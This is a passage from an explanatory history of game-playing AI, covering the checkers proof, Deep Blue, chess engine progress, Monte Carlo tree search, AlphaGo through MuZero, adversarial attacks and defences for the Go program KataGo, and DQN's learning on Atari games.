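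But a game of checkers starts with 24 pieces and has about 5 × 10^20 possible positions, far too many to store. The team therefore also searched forwards from the start of the game until the lines of play reached the databases. This was easier because players must capture when they can, so the number of pieces falls quickly.

The forward search could ignore most positions for the same reason that alpha-beta pruning works. To prove that each side can at least draw, the team had to deal with every possible move by the opponent but needed only one good reply to it. They showed that one of Black's seven possible first moves, from square 9 to square 13, leads to a draw. For the other six, they only had to show that none wins for Black, which took one adequate White reply to each.

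The search covered very roughly 10^14 positions, or one in five million of the possible positions. In July 2007 the team announced that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, as checkers grandmasters had long believed. The proof shows how to avoid losing from the start of the game, but not always how to beat an opponent who makes a mistake. Chess has far more positions, so nobody expects a similar proof for it soon.

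### Deep Blue

Deep Blue grew out of Hsu's wish to see what would happen if a good chess machine became about a thousand times faster, as he recalls in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (1999). In the 1980s he and his colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University built machines around a chip that generated chess moves. One of them, Deep Thought, searched about 700,000 positions per second, and in 1988 it became the first machine to beat a grandmaster in a tournament. Part of the team then moved to IBM and built Deep Blue. Garry Kasparov beat the first version 4–2 in February 1996.

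The version of Deep Blue that played Kasparov in May 1997 had 480 custom chips, which generated moves, evaluated positions and searched the last few levels of the tree. Thirty ordinary processors searched the upper levels and assigned work to the chips. *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001) reports that each chip could search 2 to 2.5 million positions per second. In theory, 480 chips could search about a billion, but coordinating them wasted most of that capacity. In searches longer than a minute during the match, the machine averaged 126 million positions per second. Popular accounts often repeat a higher average of 200 million, which appeared in a presentation at the Hot Chips conference.

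In three minutes, Deep Blue typically examined every line to a depth of about 12 turns, six for each side, and it followed promising sequences of forcing moves further. This combined Shannon's two strategies. The full search protected the program against simple mistakes, and the selective search found deep attacks.

Deep Blue's chips scored a position by adding up values for about 8,000 patterns. Some were as simple as a certain piece on a certain square, but others depended on several conditions. For example, a rook is usually more valuable on a column with no pawns in its way, so it received a bonus there. Deep Blue also gave a rook about half of this bonus if the pawn blocking it might capture an enemy pawn, because that capture could open the column. Campbell and colleagues think this feature was critically important in the second game of the 1997 match.

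The team set most of these values by hand, and grandmaster Joel Benjamin helped them find weaknesses. They used automated analysis in only two places. One tool looked for features that needed more context to be useful, and another showed that the team had undervalued the pawns that shelter a king. Grandmasters also prepared about 4,000 opening positions. Once a game left these positions, the program still used a database of 700,000 grandmaster games to give a small bonus to moves that strong players had chosen.

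Deep Blue won the match 3.5–2.5. Between the two matches, the team more than doubled the number of chips but spent most of its time on the evaluation function. Both changes may have been important, but the result alone doesn't show how much each contributed. Deep Blue made little use of the chance to learn from games that take little compute to play. The exact rules let it work out the effect of every move correctly as it looked ahead through billions of positions, but its knowledge of which positions were good came mainly from people.

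### Chess engines after 1997

Chess players measure strength with Elo ratings, in which the difference between two players' ratings predicts the share of the points each will win. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) puts the best chess program, Stockfish, at 3547 in July 2021. That is 665 points above the highest rating a person has ever reached, Magnus Carlsen's 2882 in 2014, and implies that Stockfish would win about 98% of the points against him. The comparison is approximate because chess programs earn these ratings by playing each other.

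Chess engines pulled ahead of the best human players gradually. World champion Vladimir Kramnik drew a match with the engine Deep Fritz in 2002, and Kasparov drew one with Deep Junior in 2003. In 2006, Kramnik lost 4–2 to a newer version of Deep Fritz.

During this period, a person with an engine could still beat an engine alone. Kasparov promoted advanced chess, in which players consult engines during the game, and played a match of it against Veselin Topalov in 1998. In a 2005 online tournament open to any combination of people and computers, teams of people and engines outplayed even Hydra, a specialised chess supercomputer. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won the tournament with three ordinary computers, ahead of grandmasters who were also using engines. In a 2010 essay, Kasparov attributed their success to their skill at directing the computers' analysis.

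This advantage faded as engines improved, though no single match marks its end. People found fewer mistakes to correct and had more chances to overrule a good move. By the late 2010s, a human partner added little or nothing at normal playing speeds. In correspondence chess, where players have days to think and may use engines, nearly all top-level games now end in draws.

Engines also began to learn how to judge positions. DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned to evaluate positions by playing against itself, beat Stockfish in 2017. In 2020 Stockfish's developers adopted a small neural network of a type Yu Nasu had designed for shogi, or Japanese chess. Each move changes only a few of the network's inputs, so the program can update its previous calculation instead of starting again. This makes the network fast enough for a deep search on an ordinary processor. In 2023 the developers removed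 the old hand-written evaluation. Stockfish now combines a learned evaluation, as in TD-Gammon, with deep alpha-beta search, as in Deep Blue.

Being able to run many games and score them exactly sped up Stockfish's progress long before it had a neural network, even though people were doing the learning. Since 2013, its developers have tested proposed changes by having the new version play the old one many times on volunteers' computers. An improvement of two Elo points raises the expected score by only about 0.3 percentage points, so detecting it can take tens of thousands of games, more than any program could play against grandmasters.

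### How much came from faster computers?

McCarthy complained in his 1997 article *AI as Sport* that chess programmers were putting competition ahead of science and relying on ever more powerful hardware. He compared them to breeders of racing flies. He believed a computer could play at champion level with far less computing than Deep Blue used, and he suggested tournaments with severe limits on computing so that programmers would have to find better ideas.

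Later engines support McCarthy's belief about computing. The 2020 blog post *Measuring hardware overhang* describes an experiment that limited how many positions Stockfish 8 could search, to imitate older machines. The engine reached Kasparov's level at about the speed of a 486 desktop computer from 1994, three years before Deep Blue's victory. The date is an estimate, because the experiment did not use a real 486 or reduce the memory to match. The result also doesn't show that programmers in 1994 could have written Stockfish 8, since its developers found many of their improvements through huge numbers of test games, which needed modern computers.

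Thompson and colleagues tried to measure how much of the progress computing power explains. They gathered the ratings of chess programs from 1957 to 2019 and of Go programs since 1990, along with the computing power each one used, measured in positions searched per second for chess and floating-point operations per second for Go. They then fitted a straight line relating ratings to the logarithm of computing power. In an appendix they repeated the analysis using changes from one observation to the next.

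| | Chess | Go |
|---|---|---|
| Elo points per tenfold increase in computing power | 242 | 246 |
| Share of variation in ratings explained | 88% | 49% |
| Elo points per tenfold increase, using changes | 93 | 209 |
| Share of variation in changes explained | 3% | 24% |

The 88% means that a chess program's computing power predicts its rating fairly well, not that faster computers caused 88% of the improvement. Search methods and evaluation functions improved over the same decades, and any progress that coincided with growth in computing power counts toward its effect in the straight-line fit. Positions per second is also an imperfect measure of hardware, because better code can search more positions on the same machine.

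The relationship in chess almost disappears in the analysis of changes, which is meant to deal with shared trends. Thompson and colleagues point out that this is a demanding test, since programmers may need time to take advantage of new hardware. Looking at changes also magnifies errors in individual ratings. The two chess results are hard to compare because this analysis uses a different sample, with 82 observations instead of 31. Thompson and colleagues base their claim that computing power causes better performance mainly on engineers' own experiments with more computing.

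A more direct approach is to vary the computing power given to the same program. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, a follow-up post from 2021, compared versions of Stockfish from 2013 and 2021. The old version needed about 32 times as much computing to match the new one, so the better software was equivalent to five doublings of computing power. Over the same eight years, good desktop processors became about eight times faster at running Stockfish, which is three doublings. The post attributes 30–50% of the progress to computing power, but it covers only a short period and very fast games.

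Other estimates vary widely. AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress* suggests, with low confidence, that better algorithms contributed 50–100% as much as better hardware, based on six areas that include chess and Go. In *The future of computer chess*, a discussion on the TalkChess forum, one contributor mentions a test in which Fruit, a strong engine from 2005, lost badly to a 2020 version of Stockfish despite having a thousand times as much thinking time. Hardware and software both clearly contributed a lot to computer chess, but these sources don't support a precise split.

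Thompson and colleagues found that the cost of the computers used for chess peaked with the Kasparov matches of 1996 and 1997, then fell. Engines kept extending their lead over people even as they ran on cheaper machines.

### What other fields took from these programs

Tesauro hoped that temporal-difference learning would be useful for controlling robots and trading in financial markets. But he saw that a trading program may have only a fixed record of past prices, while a backgammon program can generate as many games as it needs. A robot also has to learn what its movements will do, whereas a game program picks from a list of legal moves. He recommended starting with problems that researchers could mostly simulate, such as planning a robot's route.

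Some of the first practical applications of reinforcement learning came in the mid-1990s. Robert Crites and Andrew Barto used it to decide which lifts in a building should answer which calls, and Wei Zhang and Thomas Dietterich used one form of it, temporal-difference learning, to schedule preparations for space shuttle missions. Both pairs trained their systems in simulation, and both problems had clear measures of success, such as waiting time or the length of a schedule.

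Chinook's contribution was narrower. A bioinformatics company used the team's research on searching very large data sets with many processors at once. Deep Blue's chips could only play chess, though the processors directing them came from a general-purpose line of IBM computers. When IBM later built Watson to play the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, the program had to understand questions in English, and chess search didn't help with that.

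Plaat recalls that AI researchers turned to Go after 1997, but Deep Blue's methods did not carry over. Minimax search worked poorly in Go despite the game's exact scoring, and for years the best programs remained far below professional level.

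## 2006 to 2025: Go, from random playouts to learning without human games

Deep Blue beat Kasparov at chess in 1997, but no program beat one of the world's best Go players on equal terms until AlphaGo defeated Lee Sedol in March 2016. A computer can score a finished game of Go as exactly as a finished game of chess, and it can play either game as many times as its owner will pay for. Easy checking alone therefore can't explain why programs overtook people 19 years later in Go than in chess.

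Go players take turns placing black and white stones on the 361 points of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones never move, but a player can capture a group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins. White usually gets a few extra points for moving second, including a half point that rules out draws.

People end a game of Go once they agree who owns each area and which stranded stones are dead. A program can't rely on such an agreement, so Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, 2017) trained their program with the Tromp-Taylor rules, which count every stone left on the board and every empty area that borders only one colour. A program can score any position by these rules without judgement, which makes Go as easy to check as chess.

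### Why Go was harder than chess

Chess has about 30 legal moves per turn and Go about 250, so looking four moves ahead, two for each side, gives roughly 810,000 lines of play in chess and 3.9 billion in Go. This difference can't fully explain why Go was harder for computers, because backgammon has even more possibilities per turn, and TD-Gammon's evaluation function still brought it close to the level of the best human players.

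Nobody could write a good evaluation function for Go. Unlike chess pieces, Go stones are all alike, and counting them reveals little about who is winning. The result depends on which groups will survive, and a fight dozens of moves later may decide that.

Programmers also tried to learn an evaluation function from self-play, as Tesauro had done. Silver and colleagues mention two such programs, both of which used temporal-difference learning. NeuroGo trained a neural network to predict which areas each side would control, and RLGO learned a value for every possible 3-by-3 pattern of stones. Both reached only a weak amateur level, although they had exact results to learn from and no limit on practice games.

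### Monte Carlo tree search

In 2006 the French computer scientist Rémi Coulom introduced Monte Carlo tree search, which could work without an evaluation function. To judge a position, his program played the game to the end with largely random moves and recorded who won. A single playout is very weak evidence, but if Black wins 700 out of 1,000, Black is probably ahead. Backgammon players already used rollouts in a similar way, but Coulom's program also used the results to decide which moves to examine next.

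The search repeats four steps:

- starting from the current position, follow moves already in the tree, using a formula to choose among them;
- on reaching a new position, add it to the tree;
- play the game out from there and score it;
- add the result to the record of every move on the path.

Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári proposed a widely used formula for the first step, also in 2006. The program chooses the move with the highest value of:

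W/n + c × √(ln N / n)

Here n is the number of playouts that have gone through the move, W is how many of them the player to move won, and N is the number of playouts from the position as a whole. The first part favours moves that have done well. The second is a bonus for moves the program has rarely tried, and the constant c sets its size. Suppose c is 1 and the program has run 100 playouts, divided among three moves:

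| Move | Playouts | Wins | Share won | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 36 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.88 |
| B | 30 | 15 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.89 |
| C | 10 | 4 | 0.40 | 0.68 | 1.08 |

The next playout goes to C, which has the worst record, because ten games are too few to rule it out. If C loses four more in a row, its total falls to about 0.86 and the next playout goes to B. As playouts accumulate, the bonuses shrink and most playouts go to the move with the best record. When time runs out, the program typically plays the move it has tried most often.

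Plaat recalls that this overturned what he and other games researchers had learned since the 1950s. Minimax programs tried every move in case a quiet one hid a deep attack. The new method neglected most moves by design, and it worked much better in Go. It also made better use of exact scoring. Each playout continues until the rules give a result, and thousands of these results together give a rough estimate of the value of a position in the middle of the game.

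The estimate was still too rough to beat professionals. Random players miss obvious replies, so a position can look safe only because the playouts never include the right attack. Programmers wrote rules to make the playouts more sensible and to suggest moves for the tree. These rules helped Go programs reach a strong amateur level, where they stayed for years.

### AlphaGo

According to Plaat, games researchers had long considered neural networks too slow and inaccurate to be useful. That began to change in 2013, when DeepMind trained a network to play Atari games from screen images. AlphaGo combined two networks with Monte Carlo tree search. A policy network gave each legal move a probability, and a value network estimated who would win.

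DeepMind first trained the policy network to predict the moves of strong human players. It then had the network play against itself and adjusted it to favor moves from games it won. The value network learned to predict the winners of such self-play games. During a match, the search used the policy network to focus on plausible moves and judged positions by combining the value network with fast playouts.

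To include the policy network, AlphaGo's search used a different bonus:

c × P × √N / (1 + n)

P is the probability that the network gives the move. In the example above, with c still equal to 1, if P is 0.50 for move A, A's bonus is 0.50 × 10 / 61, or 0.08, and its total is 0.68. If P is only 0.02 for C, C's total is 0.42 and it stays behind A. If P is 0.40 for C, its total is 0.76 and it moves ahead. The program can therefore ignore most of the 250 legal moves without first trying each one ten times.

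In October 2015 AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0, running on 176 graphics processing units (GPUs). The version that beat Lee 4–1 in Seoul had larger networks, which DeepMind had trained over several months, and ran on 48 tensor processing units (TPUs), Google's own chips for neural networks. Its value network learned from fast games played by the whole program, including the search, which played better than the policy network alone.

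Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, recalls that commentators at first took AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game for a mistake, but that about a hundred moves later the stone proved to be in exactly the right place. He writes that AlphaGo played hundreds of thousands of games against itself in training. That figure seems too low, since the value network alone used positions from 30 million self-play games. AlphaGo lost only the fourth game, after Lee played an unexpected move 78. Hassabis posted during the game that AlphaGo had made its mistake on move 79, but that its estimate of its own chances did not fall until about move 87.

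The victory surprised most experts. In 2014 Coulom's program Crazy Stone beat a professional after being given a four-stone head start, and he told *Wired* that winning without one might take another ten years, though he disliked making predictions. Hassabis and Plaat both say that experts in general expected it to take ten more years, but both wrote after the match and name no forecasters. Lee predicted that he would win 5–0 or 4–1, even though DeepMind had already published its victory over Fan. All these people knew that Go has exact results and that programs can practise it freely, but they did not expect a program to win soon.

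### AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind described in October 2017, learned without any human games. A single network, which started with random weights, now gave both the move probabilities and the estimate of who would win. The program played against itself, running 1,600 search simulations before each move, and DeepMind trained the network to match the search results. The program improved as this process was repeated.

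This works because the search usually finds better moves than the network alone. Suppose the network gives two moves probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40. The search explores both, finds that the second leads to better positions, and sends 400 simulations through the first and 1,200 through the second. These counts give new probabilities of 0.25 and 0.75. Training shifts the network's probabilities towards these new values, so the next search starts from better suggestions and can find even better moves.

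The network also learns from the result of each game. Training reduces the following error:

(z − v)² − Σ π log p + c × (sum of the squared weights)

Here z is 1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if they lost, and v is the network's prediction of z. The network's move probabilities are p, and the search's are π. In the example, if the network predicted 0.2 and the player won, the first part of the error is 0.64. The second part is about 0.82, and would fall to 0.56 if the network's move probabilities matched the search's exactly. The last part discourages very large weights.

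Go has no dice to keep self-play varied, so DeepMind added random noise to the network's move probabilities. For the first 30 moves, the program also picked moves at random in proportion to their number of simulations, instead of always choosing the move with the most. A new version of the network replaced the current best one in self-play only if it won more than 55% of 400 games against it.

AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in three days. After 36 hours it was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee, and after 72 hours it beat that version 100–0, using 4 TPUs to the older version's 48. A larger network played 29 million games over 40 days of training, then beat AlphaGo Master 89–11. Master used the same learning method but started from human games, and it had beaten top professionals 60–0 online.

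DeepMind also trained an identical network to imitate human players. This network became better than AlphaGo Zero at predicting professional moves, but AlphaGo Zero beat it within a day of training. Learning from human games apparently helped the network at first but later limited how well it played. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many standard sequences of moves and eventually favored some that professionals had not known. It was slow to learn ladders, long chases across the board that beginners study in their first lessons.

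The network trained for 40 days without human games still needed search to play its best. In DeepMind's internal tournament, it had an Elo rating of 3,055 without search and 5,185 with it, compared with 4,858 for Master and 3,739 for the version that beat Lee.

Some of the improvement came from research outside games. AlphaGo Zero used a residual network, a design from image recognition in which each layer adds a correction to its input, which makes networks with many layers easier to train. In a separate comparison, switching from the older AlphaGo network to this design raised playing strength by more than 600 Elo points. Combining the policy and value networks added about 600 more. Go research gave other fields Monte Carlo tree search, but the strongest Go program also depended on progress in image recognition, where people label the training examples.

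### AlphaZero

AlphaGo Zero still used some knowledge specific to Go. Rotating or reflecting a Go board doesn't change what a position means, so DeepMind could turn each training position into eight. Chess lacks this symmetry because pawns move in only one direction. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaZero, which omitted this step. It learned chess, shogi and Go separately, with the same settings except for the random noise, which the team scaled to the typical number of legal moves in each game. The team also dropped the 400-game test, so self-play always used the latest network.

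| Program and game | Self-play games | Training time | Match after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, Go, smaller network | 4.9 million | 3 days | 100–0 against the version that beat Lee |
| AlphaGo Zero, Go, larger network | 29 million | 40 days | 89–11 against AlphaGo Master |
| AlphaZero, chess | 44 million | 9 hours | 28 wins, 72 draws, 0 losses against Stockfish |
| AlphaZero, shogi | 24 million | 12 hours | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses against Elmo |
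| AlphaZero, Go | 21 million | 34 hours | 60–40 against the 3-day AlphaGo Zero |

AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training and Elmo, the champion shogi program, after less than two. It learned this quickly because DeepMind used 5,000 TPUs to play the games and another 64 to train the networks. A single chip would have taken about five years to play the 44 million chess games. Each practice game takes little computation, but AlphaZero needed more games than most researchers had the computing power to play.

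Chess programmers objected that the match was unfair to Stockfish. Both sides had exactly one minute per move, so Stockfish could not spend longer on critical positions, and it had only one gigabyte of memory to store positions it had already searched. In a later version of the paper, published in *Science* in 2018, DeepMind reported a 1,000-game match under more normal conditions, in which AlphaZero won 155 games and lost 6.

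Self-play in chess had disappointed earlier researchers, as it had in Go. Silver and colleagues list several attempts, including the 1990s program NeuroChess, which learned by temporal-difference learning and won only 13% of its games against GNU Chess, a conventional program. Later programs reached master level but still used features that people had designed. AlphaZero and NeuroChess could both learn from exact game results, but AlphaZero differed in its network, computing power and use of search during training.

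AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. Silver and colleagues think Monte Carlo tree search suited a neural network because it averages many evaluations. If the network badly overrates one position, the average over hundreds of positions changes little, but minimax may choose a move because of that error. Stockfish's later success with a small neural network shows that minimax can also work with learned evaluations.

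### MuZero

AlphaZero's search used the rules to work out the position after every possible move. Outside games, exact rules for what happens next are rarely available. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) presented MuZero, which learned to predict the consequences of a move.

MuZero uses three neural networks. The first converts the board into a list of numbers called a hidden state. The second takes a hidden state and a possible move, and predicts the next hidden state and any immediate reward. The third takes a hidden state and estimates the best moves and the likely result. MuZero can search many moves ahead without using the game's rules by applying the second network repeatedly.

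To train these functions, DeepMind took a position from a self-play game, fed MuZero the next five moves played, and at each step compared its predictions with the search probabilities, the final result and any reward. The hidden state only had to contain whatever helped to predict good moves and results, so it didn't need to describe the stones on the board.

MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go. This was not guaranteed, because small errors in a learned model like MuZero's accumulate with every step, while a program with exact rules can plan many steps ahead without error (Plaat, Kosters and Preuss, 2020, *Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning for High-Dimensional Problems, a Survey*). MuZero trained with searches of about a tenth of a second, yet in Go it did as well as a program with the exact rules even when both searched for ten seconds. Longer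 searches helped MuZero much less in Atari games.

MuZero did without the rules only while looking ahead. During training, an ordinary Go or chess program still carried out each move, ended the game and reported the winner. So MuZero could correct its predictions against as many exact examples as it needed, which is a great advantage when learning a model.

### What the later programs still needed

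DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned without human games, AlphaZero dropped most of the design specific to one game, and MuZero searched without using the rules. All three still received an exact score at the end of each game and could start another immediately. DeepMind didn't test how well the programs would learn with unreliable scores or only a few thousand games, so we can't tell from these results how much the exact scores or the immediate restarts contributed.

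NeuroGo and RLGO had exact scores and unlimited practice but remained weak, so these were not enough by themselves. Even with a method that works, two games that are equally easy to check can require very different amounts of practice. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, showed this with Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. He trained about 200 networks with AlphaZero's method on boards from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9. Each time the board grew by one row and one column, the computing needed to learn perfect play rose about sevenfold. It rose more than 100,000-fold from the smallest board to the largest, although the rules and scoring stayed the same.

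The computation Jones needed rose so smoothly with board size that he could predict results on large boards from those on small ones. Hex has very simple rules, and he cautions that other games may behave differently. But his results support an explanation for the delay in Go. Exact scoring lets a program practice, and the game's difficulty determines how much practice the program needs and how good its learning method has to be.

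### Attacks on KataGo

A Go program's rating comes from games against other strong programs, which rarely play strange moves on purpose. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) tested KataGo, the strongest freely available Go program, against opponents trained only to beat it.

These opponents, called adversaries, learned much as AlphaZero did, except that they played against a fixed copy of KataGo instead of themselves. Each adversary trained only on its own moves, so that it would learn to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. Its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Training started against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved to stronger ones as the adversary began to win.

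The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, and training it took 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. It claimed one corner and scattered a few stones through KataGo's much larger territory. KataGo then passed, and the adversary ended the game by passing too. Under Tromp-Taylor rules, an area containing stones of both colours belongs to neither player, so the adversary won on its corner. A human opponent would have called the scattered stones dead and claimed the game. But KataGo had trained under Tromp-Taylor rules, and its pass lost the game under them. When Wang and colleagues prevented KataGo from passing too early, the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

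They then repeated the attack against this protected version and found a more serious weakness. The new adversary led KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounded the ring and captured it. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. Without search, the protected KataGo lost all 1,048 games. With 4,096 simulations per move, enough to make it much stronger than any person, the ordinary version lost 97% of 1,000 games. Even with ten million simulations per move, which take more than an hour on a good home computer, it lost 72% of 50 games.

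Wang and colleagues trained this adversary with about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. It is a poor Go player and loses to human amateurs. Elo ratings assume that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A should usually beat C. Results like these break that assumption, as Jones also points out. KataGo beats professionals, professionals would easily beat the adversary, and the adversary beats KataGo.

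People can use the ring attack too. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player on the research team, learned it from the adversary's games and used it without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public Go server. He also won after giving KataGo nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a professional beat almost anyone. Pelrine already knew Go well, so his wins don't show that a beginner could do the same. Others have since used the attack against several other leading Go programs.

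Exact scoring can correct a mistake only in games where the mistake occurs. KataGo's scoring correctly recorded a defeat whenever the program lost a ring of stones. But such positions had hardly ever come up in training, because its self-play opponent played the same way and did not set this trap.

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of self-play games from positions based on the attack. KataGo soon learned to defeat the original adversary, but Wang and colleagues trained that adversary further and it won 47% of games against the improved version at 4,096 simulations per move. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defences by training new adversaries against each one:

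| Defence | Type of new attack | Simulations per move by the defender | Attacks won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice from attack positions, KataGo in December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| Practice from attack positions, KataGo in December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice from attack positions, KataGo in May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring | 65,536 | 42% |
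| A different type of neural network | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The gift attack, which was new, led KataGo to give away two stones as if it could win them back, but a rule against repeating an earlier position made the recapture illegal. KataGo made this mistake even though its network receives information about which moves the rule forbids.

In the second defence, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo against an adversary, trained the adversary against the improved KataGo, and repeated this nine times. The final KataGo beat nearly all the earlier adversaries, but the last adversary still won 42% of its games with about a quarter of the computing. Another adversary, which had never played the intermediate versions, used less than 5% of the computing and won 81% of its games at 512 simulations per move. It won only 4% at 4,096 simulations, so the training had made some attacks much harder.

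Some people had blamed KataGo's vulnerability to the ring attack on its convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbouring areas and might fail to connect the distant parts of a large ring. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program with a vision transformer, a network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. The program won two of three games against professionals, but it was also vulnerable to the attack. The researchers now consider self-play a likely cause, though they have not shown this directly.

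Unlike a human challenger, the attackers could play against a fixed copy of the program as often as they liked and check its response to any position. Easily repeated games had made KataGo strong, but they also made its mistakes easy to find. Tseng and colleagues found that teaching a program to resist any particular attack takes little computing, but in their nine rounds, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing as defending against them. They suggest training against a varied population of opponents, or finding faster ways to generate attacks, so that training exposes more of the program's weaknesses before an opponent finds them.

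## 2012 to 2025: Atari and the search for one learner for many games

Deep Blue and AlphaGo were each designed to play a single game. Video games offered a way to test whether one method could learn many different tasks. The Atari 2600, a home console from 1977, has more than 500 games, including shooting, driving, boxing and maze games. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) presented free software that lets a program play these games on an ordinary computer.

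The program receives the screen, a grid of 160 by 210 coloured pixels, and picks one of 18 joystick actions. Its reward is the change in the game's score. The emulator can run 6,000 frames per second, a hundred times faster than the console, and can restart a game at once or return to any saved moment. Atari games therefore have exact scoring and a perfect simulator, as chess does. But the program isn't given the rules, and it has to work out from the pixels which object it controls.

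A large set of games also makes it harder to tailor a program to the test. Bellemare and colleagues recommended adjusting a method on five games and then testing it on 50 others, ideally only once. When they tried this with several of their own methods, one that detected objects on the screen did reasonably well on the five games and much worse on the rest. Atari's programmers had also made the games for people to enjoy, so AI researchers could not have designed them to suit their own methods.

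### How a deep Q-network learns

Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues at DeepMind introduced the deep Q-network, or DQN, in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013). They started from TD-Gammon, although many researchers had concluded that its method worked only in backgammon.

TD-Gammon estimated how good a position was, and it could use the rules to see where each move led. DQN isn't given the rules of an Atari game, so it estimates the value of each action directly. This value, written Q(s, a), is the expected total reward from taking action a in situation s and playing as well as possible afterwards, with later rewards counting for less. If each step reduces a reward by 1%, a point 100 steps away is worth about 0.37 now.

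The program repeats four steps:

- shrink the last four frames to 84 by 84 grey pixels each, and have the network estimate Q for every action;
- usually take the action with the highest estimate, but sometimes take a random one;
- hold that action for a few frames, then store what was on the screen before, the action, the reward and what was on the screen afterwards;
- draw 32 of these stored records at random and adjust the network to fit them better.

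For each record, a weight w changes by:

α × [r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)] × ∇Q(s, a)

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next situation, and max Q(s′, a′) is the estimate for the best action there. The factor γ sets the weight given to later rewards, and α and ∇Q work as α and ∇Y do in TD-Gammon's rule.

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the network estimates the value of moving left at 2.0. The program moves left, the ball breaks a brick for a reward of 1, and the network estimates the value of the best action on the next screen at 1.5. With γ at 0.99, the corrected value is 1 + 0.99 × 1.5 = 2.485, so the first estimate was 0.485 too low. If α is 0.1 and ∇Q is 0.5, the weight rises by 0.1 × 0.485 × 0.5, or about 0.024. At the end of a game, the corrected value is just the last reward.

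The store of records, called a replay memory, held the most recent million frames. Neighbouring frames look almost the same, so a network that learned from them in order would see very little variety. It could also get stuck, because if the program came to prefer moving left, most of its new experience would come from the left of the screen. Drawing from the memory at random mixes old and new experience and lets the program learn from the same event many times. *From Pixels to Actions* (Kumaran and Hassabis, 2015) reports that performance dropped severely when DeepMind switched the replay memory off.

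Point values vary enormously between games, so Mnih and colleagues trained DQN on a simplified score that counted every gain as 1 and every loss as −1. This let them use the same settings for all the games, but DQN received the same reward for hitting a 10-point target as for hitting a 1,000-point one.

### The results of 2013 and 2015

Researchers needed a common scale to compare games with such different scores. The usual choice is the human-normalised score:

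100 × (program's score − random score) / (human score − random score)

Random play gets 0% and the human player gets 100%. In Breakout, random play scored 1.2, DQN 168 and the human 31, so DQN's normalised score was 100 × 166.8 / 29.8, or 560%. The other 2013 results, converted in the same way, show how uneven its play was:

| Game | Random | DQN | Human | DQN, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.2 | 168 | 31 | 560% |
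| Pong | −20.4 | 20 | −3 | 232% |
| Enduro | 0 | 470 | 368 | 128% |
| Beam Rider | 354 | 4,092 | 7,456 | 53% |
| Space Invaders | 179 | 581 | 3,690 | 11% |
| Q*bert | 157 | 1,952 | 18,900 | 10% |
| Seaquest | 110 | 1,705 | 28,010 | 6% |

The average of the last column is 143%, although DQN scored lower than the human in four of the seven games. The median, 53%, is a better summary of its play. Mnih and colleagues thought the last three games were harder because they require long-term strategy.

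In February 2015 DeepMind published DQN's results on 49 games in *Nature*. It used the same design and settings throughout but trained a new network from scratch for each game, so each network played only one. Training took 200 million frames per game, or about 38 days of continuous play. Kumaran and Hassabis report that DQN beat earlier learning methods in 43 of the games and scored above 75% of the human level in more than half. In Breakout it learned to dig a tunnel through one end of the wall and send the ball through to destroy bricks from behind.

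### Why Montezuma's Revenge was so hard

DQN scored zero in Montezuma's Revenge, while the human tester scored more than 4,000. The player explores an underground temple and earns no points until they pick up a key. To reach it, they have to climb down a ladder, cross the room, jump over a rolling skull and climb another ladder, and most mistakes are fatal.

A program that starts with random actions almost never gets there. If every reward is 0 and the network's estimates are all 0, the corrected value is 0 + 0.99 × 0 = 0, so the error is also 0 and the weights don't change. The score in this game is exact, but it is the same for nearly everything an untrained program might do.

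A perfect simulator didn't solve the problem either. Bellemare and colleagues also tested two search methods, including a form of Monte Carlo tree search, that used the emulator to look ahead. At least one of them beat all the learning programs and simple baselines in 49 of 55 games, though each decision took around 15 seconds. The six exceptions included Montezuma's Revenge and three other games in which points are rare. With 18 actions and 60 frames per second, there are about 10^75 ways to play one second, so the search could not look far enough ahead to find a reward.

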